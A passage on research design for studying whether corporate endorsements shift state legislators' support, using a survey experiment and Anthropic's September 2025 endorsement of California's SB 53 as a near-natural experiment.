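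The researchers would need about 385 legislators in each of the three groups, or 1,155 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 60%. That is roughly one in six of the country's state legislators, so recruiting them would be difficult but perhaps possible.

To test whether legislators use a company's endorsement as information or as a cue, the researchers could tell some of them that the company expected to take customers from its competitors. If the endorsement then lost its effect, legislators had probably been treating it as a sign that the bill would work for everyone.

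A survey can't reproduce the threat of a hostile campaign, so researchers would also need to study real bills, ideally ones where a company announced its position while the text wasn't changing. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 nearly fits. Legislators made their last amendments on September 5, 2025, Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, and the Assembly voted on September 12. If forecasters had estimated the bill's chances just before and just after the endorsement, a jump in their estimates could not have come from a new amendment.

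But forecasters might have raised their estimates only because they thought Anthropic knew the bill would pass. Sponsors often keep private counts of how each colleague plans to vote. Comparing the counts from before and after the endorsement would show whether any legislators had changed their minds, and researchers could then ask those who had why they did.
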